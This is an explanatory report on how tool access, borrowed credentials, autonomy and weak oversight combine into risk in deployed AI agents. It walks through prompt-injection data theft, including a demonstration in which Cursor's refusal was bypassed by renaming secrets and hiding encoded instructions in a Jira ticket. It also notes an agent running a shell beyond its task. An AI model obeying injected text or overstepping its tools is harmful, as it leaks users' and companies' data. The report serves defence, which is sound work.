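# Risk patterns in deployments of AI agents with tool and data access across platforms

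## What is a risk pattern in an AI agent deployment?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is a function that lets the agent read data or act on another system, for example by searching a customer database or sending an email. Companies now run agents that reach many systems, and how dangerous an agent is depends heavily on its combination of properties. The risk is modest if an agent can read confidential files but can't send anything out, or if it can send messages but can't see anything confidential. If an agent can do both, a mistake or an attack can leak the files outside the company.

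A risk pattern is a set of properties that together make a deployed agent much more dangerous than each does alone. Security companies usually call this a "toxic combination", a phrase they borrowed from older kinds of access control.

### How an agent works

One hypothetical example, with common features, is a sales agent whose only recorded purpose is to produce a weekly summary of the sales pipeline (the deals the sales team hopes to close). The agent can read customer records, a shared drive and inbound email, and it can send email and post to the company's chat. It runs every Monday morning, nobody approves its steps, and it uses the administrator credentials of the employee who built it.

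On Monday, the software around the model sends it the instructions and a list of the tools it may call. The model produces a short plan and a first request, perhaps for all open deals in the customer records. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model has already received, and calls the model again. The model may then request the latest emails about a stalled deal. This loop continues until the model posts the summary and stops. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the alternative, in which a model without tools can only suggest the steps and a person has to carry them out one by one.

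An AI agent determines its sequence of tool calls as it runs, based on the task and the data it encounters. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary software, whose code a reviewer can read and trace before release. The agent's adaptability is a large part of its usefulness. To find out what an agent might do, a security team has to look at its tools, data and permissions, because its instructions describe only what it should do.

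Agents reach other platforms through connectors. Many of these follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Errico and colleagues, who work for vendors in this market, use a flight booking to explain its parts. The host is the application the user sees, and it runs the language model. The host also contains a client, which connects to the booking system's server. The client first requests a list of the server's tools, such as flight search, seat selection and payment. The model picks the search tool, and the client calls it and passes the results back to the host.

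Because every MCP server presents its tools in the same way, adding another platform to an agent takes little work and doesn't require an engineer. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects one agent to a data warehouse, two issue trackers, email and the customer support system. Each connection makes sense for daily work, but no one has checked how data can flow between the systems. The MCP standard is still changing. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed protocol-level sessions, according to the changelog from the Model Context Protocol (2026), and a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, which should make the tools easier to inventory.

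### Whose permissions the agent uses

Every tool call reaches another system under some identity, and that system grants or refuses access based on that identity. An agent may have its own account and permissions, or it may act with the rights of its current user or of whoever built it.

These arrangements differ a good deal in what they let people do. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) considers a large company's agent that has its own broad enterprise credentials. A developer who has no access to a code repository can ask the agent to fetch the contents. Goel, who works at Microsoft, recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which give the agent the user's authority and no more. These tokens take extra infrastructure to manage and can complicate work when the user's own rights are narrow. Obsidian Security, a security software vendor, calls the third arrangement, creator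 credentials, "maker mode". If an administrator builds the agent, any colleague who can invoke it effectively gets administrator permissions that nobody granted them.

Computer scientists have known the underlying problem for decades as the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program with more authority to do it for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare had given a compiler the right to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the billing information was lost. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler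 held authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file.

The compiler's permissions also violated least privilege, the principle that an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs. The compiler needed to write one statistics file but could overwrite every file stored alongside it. Similarly, the sales agent needs only read access to open deals to summarize the pipeline, but an administrator's credentials may give it access to every customer record and every folder on the shared drive.

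Tymshare's user had an account on the system, but an outsider may not need one to exploit a language model, because the model receives its instructions and the data it reads as text in the same input and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in content that the agent will read, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Errico and colleagues imagine a customer who opens a support ticket stating that, to debug the issue, the agent must collect all the logs it can reach, compress them and upload them to an outside address. An attacker could target the sales agent through inbound email, since anyone who knows the address can write to it.

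### Excessive agency and levels of autonomy

OWASP, a community project that publishes widely used rankings of software security risks, has a name for the condition that turns a misled model into a damaging one. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a system perform damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. The cause can be an attack, but also a badly worded prompt or a weak model. OWASP traces the vulnerability to three roots:

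- Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools, or functions within tools, that its job does not require. A developer wants an agent to read documents and installs an extension that can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions concern the rights behind the tool. An extension for reading a database connects under an identity that may also insert, change and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without independent verification or approval, as when an agent deletes a user's files and never asks for confirmation.

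OWASP gives an example similar to the sales agent. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but the extension it uses can also send mail. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this with an extension that only reads mail, with a read-only login to the mail service, or by requiring the user to review each draft and press "send". Any one of these would have been enough, so the theft required all three weaknesses.

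An agent may also use tools it doesn't need when nobody is attacking it. Goel built a small test agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, including a shell that could run any command. In one scenario, the agent used the shell in four of ten runs, although the task required only reading and writing files. Ten runs with one model are not enough to establish a general rate. Goel calls the underlying problem a capability–intent mismatch, meaning that the agent has been given more capabilities than its intended purpose requires.

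Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10 security risks for LLM applications, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. According to OWASP (2026), this was the first edition for which the project tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says that experts and incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells agent security products, so it has a commercial interest in that reading. Still, prompt injection has a weaker incident record than excessive agency, despite ranking first.

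Describing autonomy requires a finer scale than "excessive" or not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's remaining role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
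| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions | Plans and directs the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, takes over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Approves, rejects, supplies credentials |
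| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads the logs, presses an emergency off-switch |

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is the least obvious. When writing a report, a level 3 agent asks the user what the report should look like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. The sales agent, which posts its summary without asking anybody, is at or near level 5.

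Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised an earlier scale, with ten levels, for remote-controlled undersea work, and car makers use another for self-driving. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels to sort companies' internally built agents into risk tiers, with stricter governance at the higher tiers.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, would handle the same research request at each of the five levels of autonomy. A company can therefore make a capable agent less autonomous without replacing the model or removing a tool. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which grows with the tools available. An agent that does sums in the background all day with only a calculator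 has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has dozens of tools but checks with its user before acting has low autonomy and high agency.

Their proposal for measuring autonomy fits this argument less well. An evaluator would first run the agent alone, then add user involvement step by step until the agent passes a set score. The least involvement needed to pass would determine the agent's autonomy level. This measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability. For an agent already deployed in a company, it seems more useful to check which actions its configuration lets it take without a person's consent.

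An agent's autonomy level alone is also a poor measure of its danger. The background calculator runs at level 5 and can hardly hurt anyone. How dangerous an agent is depends on its tools, data and permissions as well as its autonomy.

### From separation of duties to toxic combinations

A risk pattern expresses that kind of judgement as a rule that flags an agent only if conditions A, B and C all hold for it. A checklist would raise a separate warning for each condition, and in a company with hundreds of agents, most would trigger at least one warning.

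Accountants have long relied on separation of duties, the rule that no single person may control two steps of a transaction that are meant to check each other. Okta's *The risk of conflicting access* gives the standard case, a finance employee who can both create and approve vendor payments. Either permission is normal on its own, but an employee with both can pay an invented supplier. Okta, which sells identity management software, calls this pair of permissions a "toxic access combination". Efecte's *Manage toxic combinations*, the documentation for a similar product, treats the phrase as another name for separation of duties.

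Cloud security companies gave the phrase a somewhat different meaning. By June 2023, Rapid7's *Uncover and Remediate Toxic Combinations with Attack Path Analysis* (2023) was applying it to publicly reachable resources that also provided a path to a sensitive database. Wiz's *The anatomy of a Toxic Combination of Risk* describes a customer database that seems manageable on its own but can be reached from a virtual machine that is exposed to the internet and vulnerable to a known exploit. Google Cloud's *Toxic combinations and chokepoints overview* gives the most exact definition: several security problems that fit a specific pattern and together open a path by which a determined attacker could reach a high-value resource. Google's software looks for these paths by simulating attacks and scores each one so that customers can decide what to fix first.

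Tenable's *The Toxic Cloud Trilogy* gives an explicit rule of this type, which flags any cloud workload that is exposed to the internet, has a critical unpatched vulnerability and holds excessive permissions. Tenable, which sells a scanner for such workloads, reports in its 2025 study that nearly 29% of organisations had at least one such workload.

Risk patterns for agents combine ideas from both traditions. The idea of a path, along which an outsider can enter through one system and leave through another, comes from cloud security. But most of the conditions in the cloud rules are defects, such as an unpatched server, while the conditions on an agent are more like the finance employee's permissions. Someone wanted the sales agent to read email, and someone wanted it to post to chat. The pattern is therefore harder to remove than a software flaw, because breaking it may mean taking away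 something useful.

### The four-part pattern and its rivals

One pattern that joins these concerns has four conditions:

1. The agent has high autonomy, roughly level 4 or 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues.
2. It has tools on several platforms.
3. Human oversight of it is weak.
4. It can reach more data than its documented purpose requires, that is, more than the organisation has recorded about what the agent is for and on which data.

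The first and third conditions overlap but differ. Autonomy concerns whether the agent stops for a person before it acts, while oversight concerns whether anyone reviews its actions, reads its logs or could halt it in time. A level 4 agent whose approver clicks "yes" to everything stops for approval but has very little oversight. The sales agent meets the first, second and fourth conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on whether anybody checks what it has done after each Monday's run.

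Other authors combine different properties. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Toxic Combinations* (2026) lists five "powers" that it describes as necessary for every useful agent: deep data access, external connectivity, lateral agency (the ability to move between environments), ingestion of untrusted content, and autonomous action. The Alliance is an industry body, but the text first appeared in March as *The Toxic Combinations of Agentic AI Risk* (2026) by Cyera, which sells data security software. Cyera's version adds that the powers become dangerous when combined with gaps in visibility, enforcement and attribution, and it supports the list with imagined cases rather than measurements.

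One of Obsidian Security's five combinations joins public access to the agent, access to sensitive data and creator credentials that belong to an administrator. This rule includes the identity behind the agent, which Cyera's powers leave out. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, names five shifts that widen what agents can do and amplify the risk, including the shifts from tools that only perceive to tools that act, and from tools written by people to tools written by AI. Two shorter rules, the "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Rule of Two", focus on what an outsider needs to steal data or trigger actions.

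The conditions a company chooses determine which agents it will find. The four-part pattern does not mention untrusted content, so it would still flag the sales agent if someone cut off its inbound email. That is reasonable if the company is worried about accidents as well as attacks, but too broad if it is worried only about attacks. The pattern can also miss harmful behaviour that involves no attacker. In one of Cyera's imagined cases, a finance agent prepares briefings for executives from valuation models and board papers. It finds a public rumour about an acquisition, combines it with the confidential projections, and writes the result into a widely shared workspace. Restricted deal data has now left the board's folder, but the pattern would not flag the agent, because the agent needed those documents for its documented purpose and so does not meet the fourth condition.

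## Which capabilities together let an outsider steal data or trigger actions?

To steal data through an agent, an outsider needs a way to put text in front of the model, something worth stealing within the agent's reach, and a route out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". As Willison (2025) defines it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an agent has the trifecta if it combines:

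- Access to private data. This is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools in the first place.
- Exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker controls and that can reach the model. Emails, web pages and shared documents all qualify.
- The ability to communicate externally. Sending email is the obvious way, but any web request will do, because the agent can write the stolen data into the address it requests. Loading an image makes such a request, and so does a link that the user clicks.

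The theft fails if any one of these is missing. An agent that has private data and email but reads no untrusted content never receives the outsider's instructions. It might still email a file to the wrong person, but nobody outside can make it do so. An attacker who controls an agent without private data has nothing to steal, and one who controls an agent that can't send anything can't get the data out.

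Users can easily combine all three capabilities by accident, since one connection often supplies more than one of them. An inbox, for example, contains private correspondence and accepts messages from anyone who knows the address. Willison's most extreme example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a service that stores software projects. An agent using that server could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, read private projects, and publish proposed code changes that the attacker could then view.

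Willison lists 17 products and features that this kind of theft had affected by June 2025, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. When a company connects tools from several suppliers itself, no single vendor can do that. A filter that catches most injections isn't enough, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until one version works. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the defences outside the model switched off, a persistent automated attacker eventually got past even the most robust of the tested models in about a third of scenarios.

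### How the theft works

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides the theft into three phases. In its example, a user asks an assistant for the latest social media posts about a security conference. The assistant has tools to search the social network, read files on the user's computer and send email.

1. Ingestion: The attacker has already published a post that mentions the conference and also contains instructions for any AI assistant that reads it. The search tool returns this post along with the others, and it becomes part of the text the model works from.
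2. Collection: The model treats the instructions as part of its task. It calls the file tool and reads a configuration file that contains access keys for other services.
3. Disclosure: The model calls the email tool and sends the contents of the file to the attacker. The user receives the list of posts as usual.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the model, the application and every MCP server are secure on their own, and that the attacker doesn't know which files or tools the victim has. Without breaking into anything, the attacker can steal data with only a place to plant the text and an address at which to receive the data. Reviewing the tools individually would reveal nothing wrong, because the search tool can't read local files and the file tool can't send anything, but the model can combine them. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,360 public MCP servers and found tools that could be part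 of such a chain on more than a quarter of them.

They trace the problem to two gaps in MCP. It doesn't isolate the content a tool returns from the model's decision about which tool to call next. It also doesn't enforce least privilege, so the file and email tools stay available even when the request is only for social media posts.

The isolation gap may never have a complete fix, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Developers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as the Tymshare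 compiler, but they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a language model. David C recommends relying mainly on conventional software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model has read.

### The Jira and Cursor case

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, demonstrates the whole chain with widely used products, including Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Jira, where development teams track bugs and tasks. Developers connect the two through MCP so that the agent can read a Jira ticket and start work on it.

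Many companies automatically copy requests from customer support software, such as Zendesk, into Jira, so an attacker without a Jira account can create a ticket by emailing the support address. When a developer asks Cursor for help with that ticket, the agent reads the attacker's text.

Marina Simakov, the Zenity researcher who ran the tests, first wrote a ticket that openly asked for API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in to other services. Cursor refused, citing good security practice. Simakov then referred to the secrets by a harmless everyday name, and Cursor found an access token in the project's files and sent it out.

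In another test, Simakov stored dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service outside the project and turned on Cursor's External-File Protection, which did not stop the agent from reading files there. Cursor rejected several tickets before it accepted one that hid encoded instructions in a troubleshooting request. Cursor then found the credentials and prepared a web request to send them to an outside site. Simakov had turned off auto-run, so Cursor waited for approval before sending the request. With auto-run on, it would have sent the credentials automatically.

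Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) identifies which tool supplied each part of the trifecta. The Jira connection supplied the untrusted content, Cursor's access to the local file system supplied the private data, and its ability to make web requests supplied the route out. Snyk Labs calls a tool that can send data out a "public sink". Jira could also be a sink, because Cursor can post a secret as a comment on the ticket, and some companies copy comments back to the support system. Other tools could fill the same roles. For example, an attacker might plant the untrusted content in a proposed code change on GitHub, and the agent might take the data from a database.

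The editor had built-in file access and could make web requests, so a developer who connected Jira completed the trifecta by adding just one tool.

Zenity Labs reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor's team replied that it was a known issue and that users should review every MCP server and connect only those that access trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with Jira, because it looks like an internal system and a developer may not know that the support inbox feeds into it. Whether content is trustworthy depends on who can write it, and the system's name may reveal little about that.

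Zenity and Snyk both sell products against such attacks, and this was a demonstration with no real victim. Models have since become harder to fool, so Simakov's exact tickets might fail today. But an attacker with a better-worded ticket could still use the same three tools to carry out the attack.

### Meta's Rule of Two

An outsider may want to trigger an action rather than steal data. Suppose an agent reads invoices from suppliers and updates their bank details in the payment system, but can't send anything outside the company. It doesn't have the lethal trifecta, which requires external communication, but a forged invoice could still make it replace a real supplier's account number with the attacker's.

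Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Meta published the rule on 31 October 2025 and credits both Willison's trifecta and a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
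- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent changes state when it alters something outside the model, for example by overwriting a record, deleting a file or making a purchase. The invoice agent has all three properties.

A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same context window, which is the running text of instructions, messages and tool results that it works from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

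Meta illustrates the three permitted pairs of capabilities with an imaginary email assistant that, without the restriction, could read spam, search the user's inbox and send messages. It also gives another example of each pair.

| Properties kept | Property restricted | The email assistant | Another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C, changing state or communicating | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, but asks before it books or pays |
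| A and C | B, sensitive systems and private data | Has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | A research assistant browses the web in an isolated browser with no saved logins |
| B and C | A, untrustworthy inputs | Reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | An internal coding agent changes production systems, but reads only material filtered by who wrote it |

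Several of these designs limit the third property without removing it. The email assistant in the first row still sends email, and the travel assistant still makes purchases. But the travel assistant may visit only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has composed itself. That restriction would have blocked the web request in Simakov's test, where Cursor wrote the credentials into the address.

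An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C, browsing the internet without access to anything sensitive. When it moves on to internal systems, it gains B and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages stay in the context window, and any instructions hidden in them can still take effect. An agent that regained its communication tools could then send out any internal data it had read. Conventional software has to enforce the switch, because by then the model may be following the attacker's instructions.

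Meta's simplified advice to developers is to stop an attack from passing from untrusted content (A) to private data (B) to external communication or state changes (C). This order is slightly too narrow, because if an agent reads confidential files first and then opens a malicious web page, the page can make it send the files already in its context window. It seems safer to restrict C once the session contains both untrusted content and private data, in whichever order they arrived.

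### Applying the rules to the sales agent

The sales agent has the lethal trifecta because it reads email from anyone, can open customer records and can send email. It also breaks the Rule of Two because nobody approves its steps.

The easiest fix is to remove the agent's ability to send email, which it doesn't need for its weekly summary. The agent would then post only to the company's chat. That removes the trifecta as long as no outsider can read the channel and the chat software doesn't load links or images automatically, since loading them could send data out. It is less clear whether this setup satisfies the Rule of Two, because posting a message changes state. But Meta lets its email assistant write to trusted recipients, and a single channel that only employees can read seems equivalent.

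If the sales agent could also edit customer records, a stranger's email could make it alter or delete deals without sending anything outside. The Rule of Two would flag such an agent even though the trifecta would not.

Cutting off inbound email may still leave the agent exposed. Customer records often include text that outsiders wrote, such as messages from a contact form on the company's website, and the shared drive may hold documents that customers sent. As with Jira, the company would have to find out where the content in each system comes from.

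A third option is to split the work into two sessions. One reads the email without access to the records, and the other reads the records and writes the summary. This helps only if the first session passes on something too limited to contain instructions, such as a deal number and a date. A free-text summary of the email may carry the attacker's instructions into the second session.

The Rule of Two also flags the hypothetical finance agent, which the four-part pattern missed. That agent mixed a public rumour with confidential projections in a shared workspace, and it had all three properties even though nobody was attacking it. The lethal trifecta would flag it only if outsiders could read the workspace.

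### Are two properties safe?

Meta first illustrated its rule with three overlapping circles and labelled the areas where only two overlap "safe". Willison (2025), in the blog series *Prompt injection*, praised the rule as the best practical advice available while no defence against injection is reliable. But he objected to the label because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair of capabilities would make the rule less simple.

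Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter for its user's security, for example when it runs in a sealed-off test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule work differently for harmful actions than for theft. If every system that matters counts as sensitive, a single tool that can change such a system gives an agent both B and C. An outsider can then trigger a harmful action whenever untrusted input reaches the agent. A reviewer who takes B to mean "private data" will miss some of these agents. For example, an agent that reads public comments and posts replies from a company's social media account has no access to private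 data, but a stranger could make it publish something defamatory.

Ayzenberg's definition also covers only the agent's user. Meta's research assistant can fill in forms and send many requests to any website. An attacker could use it to send spam to other people, and its user might never notice. Meta does list the spread of spam among the threats its rule isn't designed to stop.

Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke sells AI security software, finds a weakness in each of the three permitted pairs. He points out in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries* (2025) that attackers regularly take over legitimate email accounts and write to the victim's contacts, so mail from a trusted sender may still contain an injection. A trusted colleague may also forward a stranger's message in good faith. An email assistant that reads only trusted mail is therefore still exposed, but the restriction makes an attack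 harder. The attacker has to compromise a contact's account or persuade someone to forward a message, whereas without the restriction a single email to the assistant's user is enough.

Rebholz accepts that an email assistant without access to the user's mail is secure, but it isn't much use. Meta acknowledges this kind of trade-off and lets developers choose the pair of capabilities that suits their users. For an agent meant to work with private data, the realistic choice is between filtering its inputs and restricting its actions.

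The remaining objection is that asking a person to confirm each action shifts the burden to the user, which Rebholz says is known to fail. Zenity Labs describes auto-run as a common setting in Cursor because approving every tool call is exhausting, and people who have switched approval off get no protection from it. But in Simakov's test with the cloud credentials, approval was the last barrier between the attacker and the data. Approval probably works best when the agent asks rarely and shows the user something easy to judge, such as a draft email to an unfamiliar address.

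Meta concedes that human approval works poorly for some tasks, such as background processes, and is looking into AI agents that would supervise other agents. A supervising agent would also be a language model, so an attacker's text might mislead it too.

David C recommends a stricter principle, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A support agent that reads a customer's message could then look up that customer's orders but nobody else's. The principle also covers the social media agent, because a stranger has no right to post from the company's account. It is harder to apply to Cursor, because an agent that lost access to the source code whenever it read an outside ticket couldn't fix the bug the customer had reported. The developer would have to let it keep access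 to the code while blocking its access to credentials and outside websites, which is close to what the Rule of Two would require.

Meta acknowledges that following its rule doesn't protect a company against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or against injections with milder effects, such as false information in an answer. A design that satisfies the rule can also fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other established principles. Its internal coding agent shows why a company needs both. The agent reads only vetted material, so the rule lets it change production systems with little human intervention. If it misunderstands a legitimate request, it could delete a production database, and only the limits on its credentials would contain the damage.

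## How do borrowed credentials and missing owners raise the risk?

An agent can reveal confidential data even if no attacker has planted text for it to read. If the agent has more authority than the person using it, that person may be able to get the data just by asking. The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two can miss such cases, because the person asking may be an ordinary employee and the data may never leave the company. The risk in these cases depends on whose credentials the agent uses, who can use the agent, and whether anyone is responsible for it.

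### Creator credentials and organisation-wide sharing

Suppose the sales agent also answers questions, and the employee who built it shares it with the whole company. A contractor with no rights to the customer database can then get its contents:

1. The builder, who administers the database, connects the agent to it and logs in once. The agent keeps using that login.
2. The builder shares the agent with everyone so that colleagues can ask about deals.
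3. The contractor asks the agent for every customer's contact details and contract value.
4. The agent queries the database with the builder's credentials. The database checks the administrator's rights and returns the records.
5. The agent passes the records to the contractor. The database's log attributes the query to the administrator.

Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, warns that this use of the builder's credentials can lead to oversharing. *AI Agent Toxic Combinations* (Aman A., 2026), an article for Obsidian Security, calls public or company-wide access with an administrator's credentials the most common critical combination, but gives no counts to support this.

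Sharing an agent that runs on its builder's credentials can expose data to people who lack the builder's access. This risk also depends on the agent accepting open-ended requests. If the agent could only return a weekly summary, a contractor using it would see only that summary.

Switching the agent to each user's own credentials removes this risk. The database would then deny the contractor access, while salespeople would still get the records they could already open. Sharing the agent only with people who have the same access as the builder also works, but someone has to keep the list of those people up to date.

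Builders often have a sensible reason for using their own credentials. Duffy (2026), posting on a Microsoft support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for handling internal requests, and thought it was enough for the builder to have read-only access. The "maker-provided credentials" setting worked. Read-only access stops colleagues from changing anything through the agent, but it doesn't determine who should be allowed to read the data. Microsoft (2026) says it repeatedly finds security gaps that began as small, well-meant choices like this.

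User credentials also don't work for every agent. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, points out that an autonomous agent has no signed-in user whose rights it can borrow. The sales agent has this problem on its Monday run, so the company could give that run a separate account that can read only open deals. When employees ask the agent questions, it could use their own rights.

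Microsoft scheduled the general release of a control that lets administrators block maker credentials for 25 August 2026, according to a notice reposted by itelio, an IT services firm. The control is off by default. Another control, still in development in July according to Microsoft's roadmap (2026), would instead stop people from sharing agents that rely on these credentials. Restricting sharing seems better, since an agent that only its builder can use gives nobody else new access.

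### Ambient authority

Creator credentials can give an agent authority that its task doesn't need. So can ambient authority, which Goel defines as the credentials and permissions that a program inherits from the environment it runs in. For example, a server may store access keys in its environment variables, settings that programs on the server can read. An agent that can run commands there can use the keys, even if nobody meant it to have them.

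The capability–intent mismatch described earlier comes from the tools someone chose to give the agent, whereas ambient authority comes from the environment the agent runs in. Goel adds a third problem, composition, in which individually harmless tool calls are chained together, as Zhao and colleagues described.

These problems occur together in Goel's enterprise scenario, where a company-wide agent can fetch code for developers who aren't allowed to open it. Such an agent also makes a stolen employee account more useful to an attacker, who could normally reach only what that employee can. Through the agent, the attacker can retrieve other source code, have it summarised and send it out, without exploiting any software flaw.

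Goel tested some of this with the GPT-5.1 agent. When the environment contained secrets, the agent exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, it exposed none and still completed every task. Filtering the content that the agent read was less effective, reducing successful prompt injections from nine runs in ten to five. Ten runs again can't establish a general rate, but the difference makes sense because removing the secrets leaves the agent with none to expose.

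### Orphaned agents

If the sales agent's builder leaves the company, the agent may keep running every Monday even after the IT department disables the builder's account. Disabling the account stops the builder from logging in, but it doesn't necessarily cancel a key or token that another system has already issued to the agent. The agent may keep administrator access that the company believes it has withdrawn.

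An orphaned agent can still act in a connected system because its credential still works. Without an owner, nobody is likely to notice a problem, correct outdated instructions or switch the agent off. Revoking the credential removes this risk because the agent can no longer log in. Assigning a new owner doesn't itself reduce the agent's access, but the new owner can decide whether to reduce it. That decision may be hard if the previous owner left no record of who depends on the agent.

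Few companies have a routine for retiring agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals conducted in January 2026. Only 21% of respondents reported a formal decommissioning process, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2026) calls the leftover permissions and credentials "retirement debt". According to the release, Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's own analysts handled the data.

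### Shared accounts and secrets in configuration

A service account is an account for software rather than for a person. Suppose one agent schedules meetings and another answers payroll questions, and both use the same service account. The account needs access to calendars and salaries, so the scheduling agent can read salaries too. Anyone who steals the account's credentials from either agent also gets access to both calendars and salaries.

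Aman A. reports that this pattern is especially common in Salesforce Agentforce and n8n, two products for building agents and automated workflows, where shared credentials are a default. Shared accounts also make an incident harder to investigate, because the log may record only the account. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations in a different survey, commissioned by the vendor Aembit, couldn't clearly tell human activity from agent activity. Two agents that share an account are probably no easier to tell apart.

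When several agents share a highly privileged account, a thief who steals its password or key can reach everything the account can, and every place a copy is stored is another place to steal it from. If the company never replaces the password or key, a stolen copy works indefinitely. Regular replacement limits that period, but an agent that only schedules meetings can still read salaries if the shared account can. Giving each agent its own account, with only the permissions it needs, removes both the sharing and the excess access.

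Builders sometimes paste a password or key into an agent's configuration. Anyone who can open the configuration can then copy the secret and log in to the system it unlocks, bypassing any restrictions on the agent's behaviour. Microsoft lists these hard-coded credentials among ten common risks for Copilot Studio agents.

Aman A. describes a worse version in which the agent also works across several applications and has no declared owner. Access to one application can lead to access to the next, the company misses the copy in the configuration when it routinely replaces keys, and nobody is responsible for fixing it. To fix this, the company has to remove the secret from the configuration and cancel it, since someone may already have copied it. The agent can instead fetch a credential from a protected store when it needs one.

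### Shadow agents and unapproved tool servers

A shadow agent runs without the security team's knowledge or approval. An employee might connect one to an MCP server found online because it offers a tool for converting documents. The server's operator receives every document the agent sends to the tool. The operator also writes the tool's description and controls its results, both of which the model reads. One connection can therefore leak private data and bring in untrusted content.

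The agent's shadow status matters because nobody has checked its connection to the unapproved server, which links to an outside domain and so gives data a path out. Blocking connections to unapproved servers closes that path even if the security team never finds the agent. Registering the agent without examining the server would leave the path open.

In the survey of 418 professionals, 82% said that their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said that this had happened more than once. Yet 68% had high confidence in their view of the agents they run. Respondents most often found the unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms (47%). The 82% figure covers only agents that had been found, so it doesn't show how many enterprises "have" unknown agents, as the press release's headline claims.

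The survey also found that 65% had had at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Data exposure was the most common consequence (61%), followed by operational disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%). These figures don't separate incidents involving shadow agents from others, so they can't show how much harm shadow agents cause.

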